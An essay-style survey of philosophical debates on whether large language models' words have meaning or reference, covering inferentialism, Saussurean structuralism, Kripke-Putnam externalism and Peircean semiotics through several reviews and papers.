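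### Difference or inference

Wolfendale is sympathetic to structuralism. When he first came across word2vec, about ten years before his review, he thought it was the clearest vindication of Saussure yet. But he thinks Weatherby has chosen the wrong relation. In Wolfendale's view, words get their meaning mainly from the inferences people can draw between sentences, rather than from the differences between individual signs.

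Weatherby identifies meaning with what Frege called *Bedeutung*, usually translated as "reference". Wolfendale points out that Frege's *Sinn*, or sense, is much closer to what we ordinarily call meaning. Weatherby's mistake makes Frege's tradition look as if it has to start from reference. According to Wolfendale, the more important difference is that Saussure starts with signs, while Frege starts with whole sentences because only a sentence can be true or false. A philosopher can start with sentences and still explain their meaning through their relations to other sentences.

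The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed inferentialism, and Robert Brandom extended it. Inferentialists hold that to understand a sentence is largely to know what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out, and that a word's meaning is what it contributes to such inferences. For example, anyone who understands "west" and "east" can infer from "Los Angeles is to the west of New York" that New York is to the east of Los Angeles.

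The days of the week show how this differs from a simple comparison of contexts. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" can replace each other in most sentences, so a table of neighbouring words makes them look almost the same. But if today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday, while if today is Wednesday, tomorrow is not Tuesday. Such inferences put the seven days in order, but nobody could work out from them alone what day it is today.

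For that, people need a connection between language and the world. Sellars called it a language-entry move when someone looks out of the window and says that it is raining. Picking up an umbrella after hearing that it is raining is a language-exit move. Wolfendale thinks inference matters more than either because it connects everything else. A blind biologist can understand the word "tiger" without being able to recognise a tiger by sight, but a biologist who doesn't know that tigers are animals doesn't understand it. Similarly, a parrot that says "that's red" whenever it sees something red doesn't understand "red", because it doesn't know that red things are coloured and aren't green.

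This account is still relational, and Wolfendale accepts that it is arguably a form of structuralism. It fills a gap in Saussure's theory. He treated the combinations that speakers use to express their thoughts as part of parole, so he said little about how one sentence supports another. The account also helps with his problem of content, since "follows from" is a more specific relation than "differs from". Text contains plenty of evidence about inferences, as Merrill and colleagues showed for idealised speakers.

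Wolfendale criticizes language models for learning implications together with connotations and not separating them. People can draw much the same conclusions from "that's strange" as from "that's queer" in its older sense, but "queer" brings other subjects to mind and can affect where a conversation goes. He thinks this mixture explains why models were better at keeping their style consistent than their claims. He therefore suggests that models capture language as something "pre or proto-cognitive", whereas Weatherby wants to leave cognition out. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer may separate implications from connotations better, especially if their training rewards steps or results that someone can check.

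On an inferentialist view, meaning something requires taking part in giving and asking for reasons. A person who asserts that there is a cat in the garden entitles others to repeat it, and can withdraw that entitlement by admitting to being unsure. Today's models can give reasons and correct themselves when challenged, so they are much less like the parrot than an image classifier is. The quality of their reasons doesn't settle the harder question of whether they also take responsibility for what they assert.

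### How far the autonomy of language goes

Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, admires Weatherby's book but notes some omissions. The book seems to assume Indo-European languages when it discusses language in general, and its examples come only from English and German, which are closely related. A theory of all language should also work for Arabic, where roots and patterns motivate much of the vocabulary. Large models learn many unrelated languages, which helps Weatherby's case, but this doesn't show that all those languages have the structure he describes, only that one method can learn them.

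Kirschenbaum also regrets the lack of any discussion of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Saussure did discuss it, noting that speech disorders are closely tied to writing disorders. He inferred that people have a general faculty for signs, beyond the organs they use to produce them. Aphasia could also provide a test of Weatherby's separation of language from thought. If people who have lost most of their language can still reason well, then language and thought can be separated in humans as well as in theory, but this would not show that language could have developed without thought.

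A harsher critic could call the autonomy of language a dogma, because neither a model's successes nor its failures do much to test it. A structuralist can take a model's good writing as evidence that language works without reference, and can explain its factual errors by saying that reference was always secondary.

Weatherby has a partial answer to his critics. He told Manley that the book is a thought experiment, and that joining literary theory to cognitive and data science might not work at all. He also said that models don't really settle whether cognition is separate from culture in human minds. This is a reasonable defence of the book as a thought experiment, since setting thought and reference aside may be a good way to study signs. It gives less support to his claim that language has already been captured along its most essential axis, because his critics dispute whether reference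 belongs on that axis.

Manley also raised Bernard Geoghegan's argument that there is something technocratic about structuralist analysis. Weatherby replied that his book is a work of theory, and that he couldn't get from historical accounts like Geoghegan's to the analysis he wanted. This distinguishes the two projects but doesn't show that Geoghegan is wrong.

### Words that refer through their history

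The community could also connect a model's words to things, as the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They accept that an arrangement of symbols can't determine what the symbols refer to, but point out that the words in a model's training text also have a history.

Suppose that ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a friend called Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has never met Peano, and all he knows about him comes from one mistaken sentence in an article. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. But his use of "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he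 got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

According to externalist theories, reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed this idea for names, and Putnam developed it for words such as "water". In one of Putnam's examples, many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false. Their own knowledge of the language doesn't distinguish the two trees, so they rely on experts who can tell them apart. Saussure likewise thought that no single speaker has the complete language. But he thought the community fixes a word's value, while Putnam thought it also helps to fix the referent.

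If history is enough for Luke, it could be enough for a model that has read the same article. Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether the model belongs to the community. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with others only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would probably say he had joined our community and could refer to Peano. But a critic could say that we accept Izzy so readily because he is a person.

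Membership in a linguistic community may also require an intention. Luke needn't intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because that person is Gödel. He may need a less demanding intention, to use the name as his community does. Children seem to have this intention before they can explain what a community is, and ants don't have it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

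Others think the argument fails here. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) stresses that Kripke himself required an intention to defer to earlier users. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, quotes the passage where Kripke writes that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. A model that merely continues a pattern of use would not meet this requirement.

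Ostertag also argues that history alone can't determine the right referent. The history of the word "water" goes back to H₂O, but it also goes back to oxygen, which was present wherever H₂O was. Deferring to chemists who use "water" only for pure samples may not help, because chemists also use the word in different ways for different experiments. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that earlier speakers fixed the referent when they began to use "water" for the liquid, and that a model inherits it. That would rule out oxygen, but the model would still need some way to inherit the referent, which Kripke's intention provides.

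Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the theory from the opposite direction. As internalists, they hold that meaning depends on a speaker's own mind. They allow that causal history may help with names and natural kinds, but ask what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to, if not to concepts. Words such as "here" and "us" need a speaker who is somewhere and has someone in mind. In their view, it is people who refer to things, not words. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same visual information, and the difference is in what the reader believes produced it.

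They still want to call a model's claims true or false. They propose that a model's summary of research on electrons can be about electrons even if the model doesn't refer to them, because the summary has the same subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This is useful for checking facts, but it makes the summary's subject matter depend again on how a community uses words.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their result is modest, because they distinguish between a word referring and a speaker referring, as in the railway station announcement. "Peano" could refer to Peano in a model's sentence even though nobody was using it to refer to him. To mean something by its words, a subject would need at least the thin intention, which the history of those words can't supply.

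### Signs that people interpret

Picca (2025) argues in *Not Minds, but Signs* that a model's text gets its meaning when people read it. In Peirce's terms, the model produces the material form of a sign but has no experience of the object, and people form the interpretants. Picca calls the outputs "ensembles of signifiers" that still need a context. He compares them to Luciano Berio's *Sequenza I*, which Eco used as an example of an open work because its score allows many different performances. The person who writes the prompt also contributes to the meaning. For example, when asked to describe a universal basic income from four political standpoints, ChatGPT presented it as freedom from bureaucracy from the libertarian standpoint and as a way of sharing wealth from the socialist one.

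People can find meaning where nobody put any. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) cites the Dadaists, who tried to break with sense by putting words together arbitrarily, but whose readers interpreted the results anyway. So a text can make sense to us without that proving its source understood it. The paper argues that models' texts are intelligible because they revive patterns of past human use. It places meaning in shared practices of writing and interpretation, so readers don't produce it alone either.

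But a Dada poem leaves readers much freer to interpret it than most of what models write. Picca had ChatGPT put the opening of Dante's *Inferno* into internet slang. Dante's narrator has lost the straight path in a dark forest, and in ChatGPT's version his GPS is to blame. Picca interprets this as a spiritual crisis turned into a technical fault. That interpretation is his own, but the text already linked losing one's way to a navigation device when he read it. A reader's interpretation doesn't explain how that link got there, but internal states in the model that relate paths to navigation might.

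Individual readers can't fix values any more than individual speakers can. Someone who takes "sheep" in a model's text to mean goats has misread it by the standards of English, so the reader's signified also depends on the community. Baggio and Murphy see a practical danger in leaving meaning entirely to readers. If "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only because of how people interpret it, we may have only competing interpretations to check a model's text against.

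A stricter version of the view is that models handle only signifiers. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as manipulating symbols that are "already meaningful to humans". On this account, a person can go from the word "Paris" to the city, while a model can go only to other words. This is an argument about reference, like the complaint that a text-only model has never seen a tree, and the paper accepts that models are systematically sensitive to relations of meaning. For Saussure, a form is a signifier only because it goes with a signified, so a model with no signifieds would be handling marks that are signifiers for us.

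Picca concludes that models have no mental states or intentions, and belong with the printing press and the encyclopedia as tools that change how people use signs. This fits much of what people do with models, but it is harder to apply when nobody reads the text. Wolfendale describes an office where one employee uses a model to expand a few points into a long report, and a colleague uses another to reduce the report to a few points. Suppose that the points survive and that nobody reads the full report. The employees interpret what goes in and what comes out, but the second model has to recover the points from the report without their help. We can accept that the models' own states, and the English they both learned, helped preserve the points, even if we don't call either model a subject.
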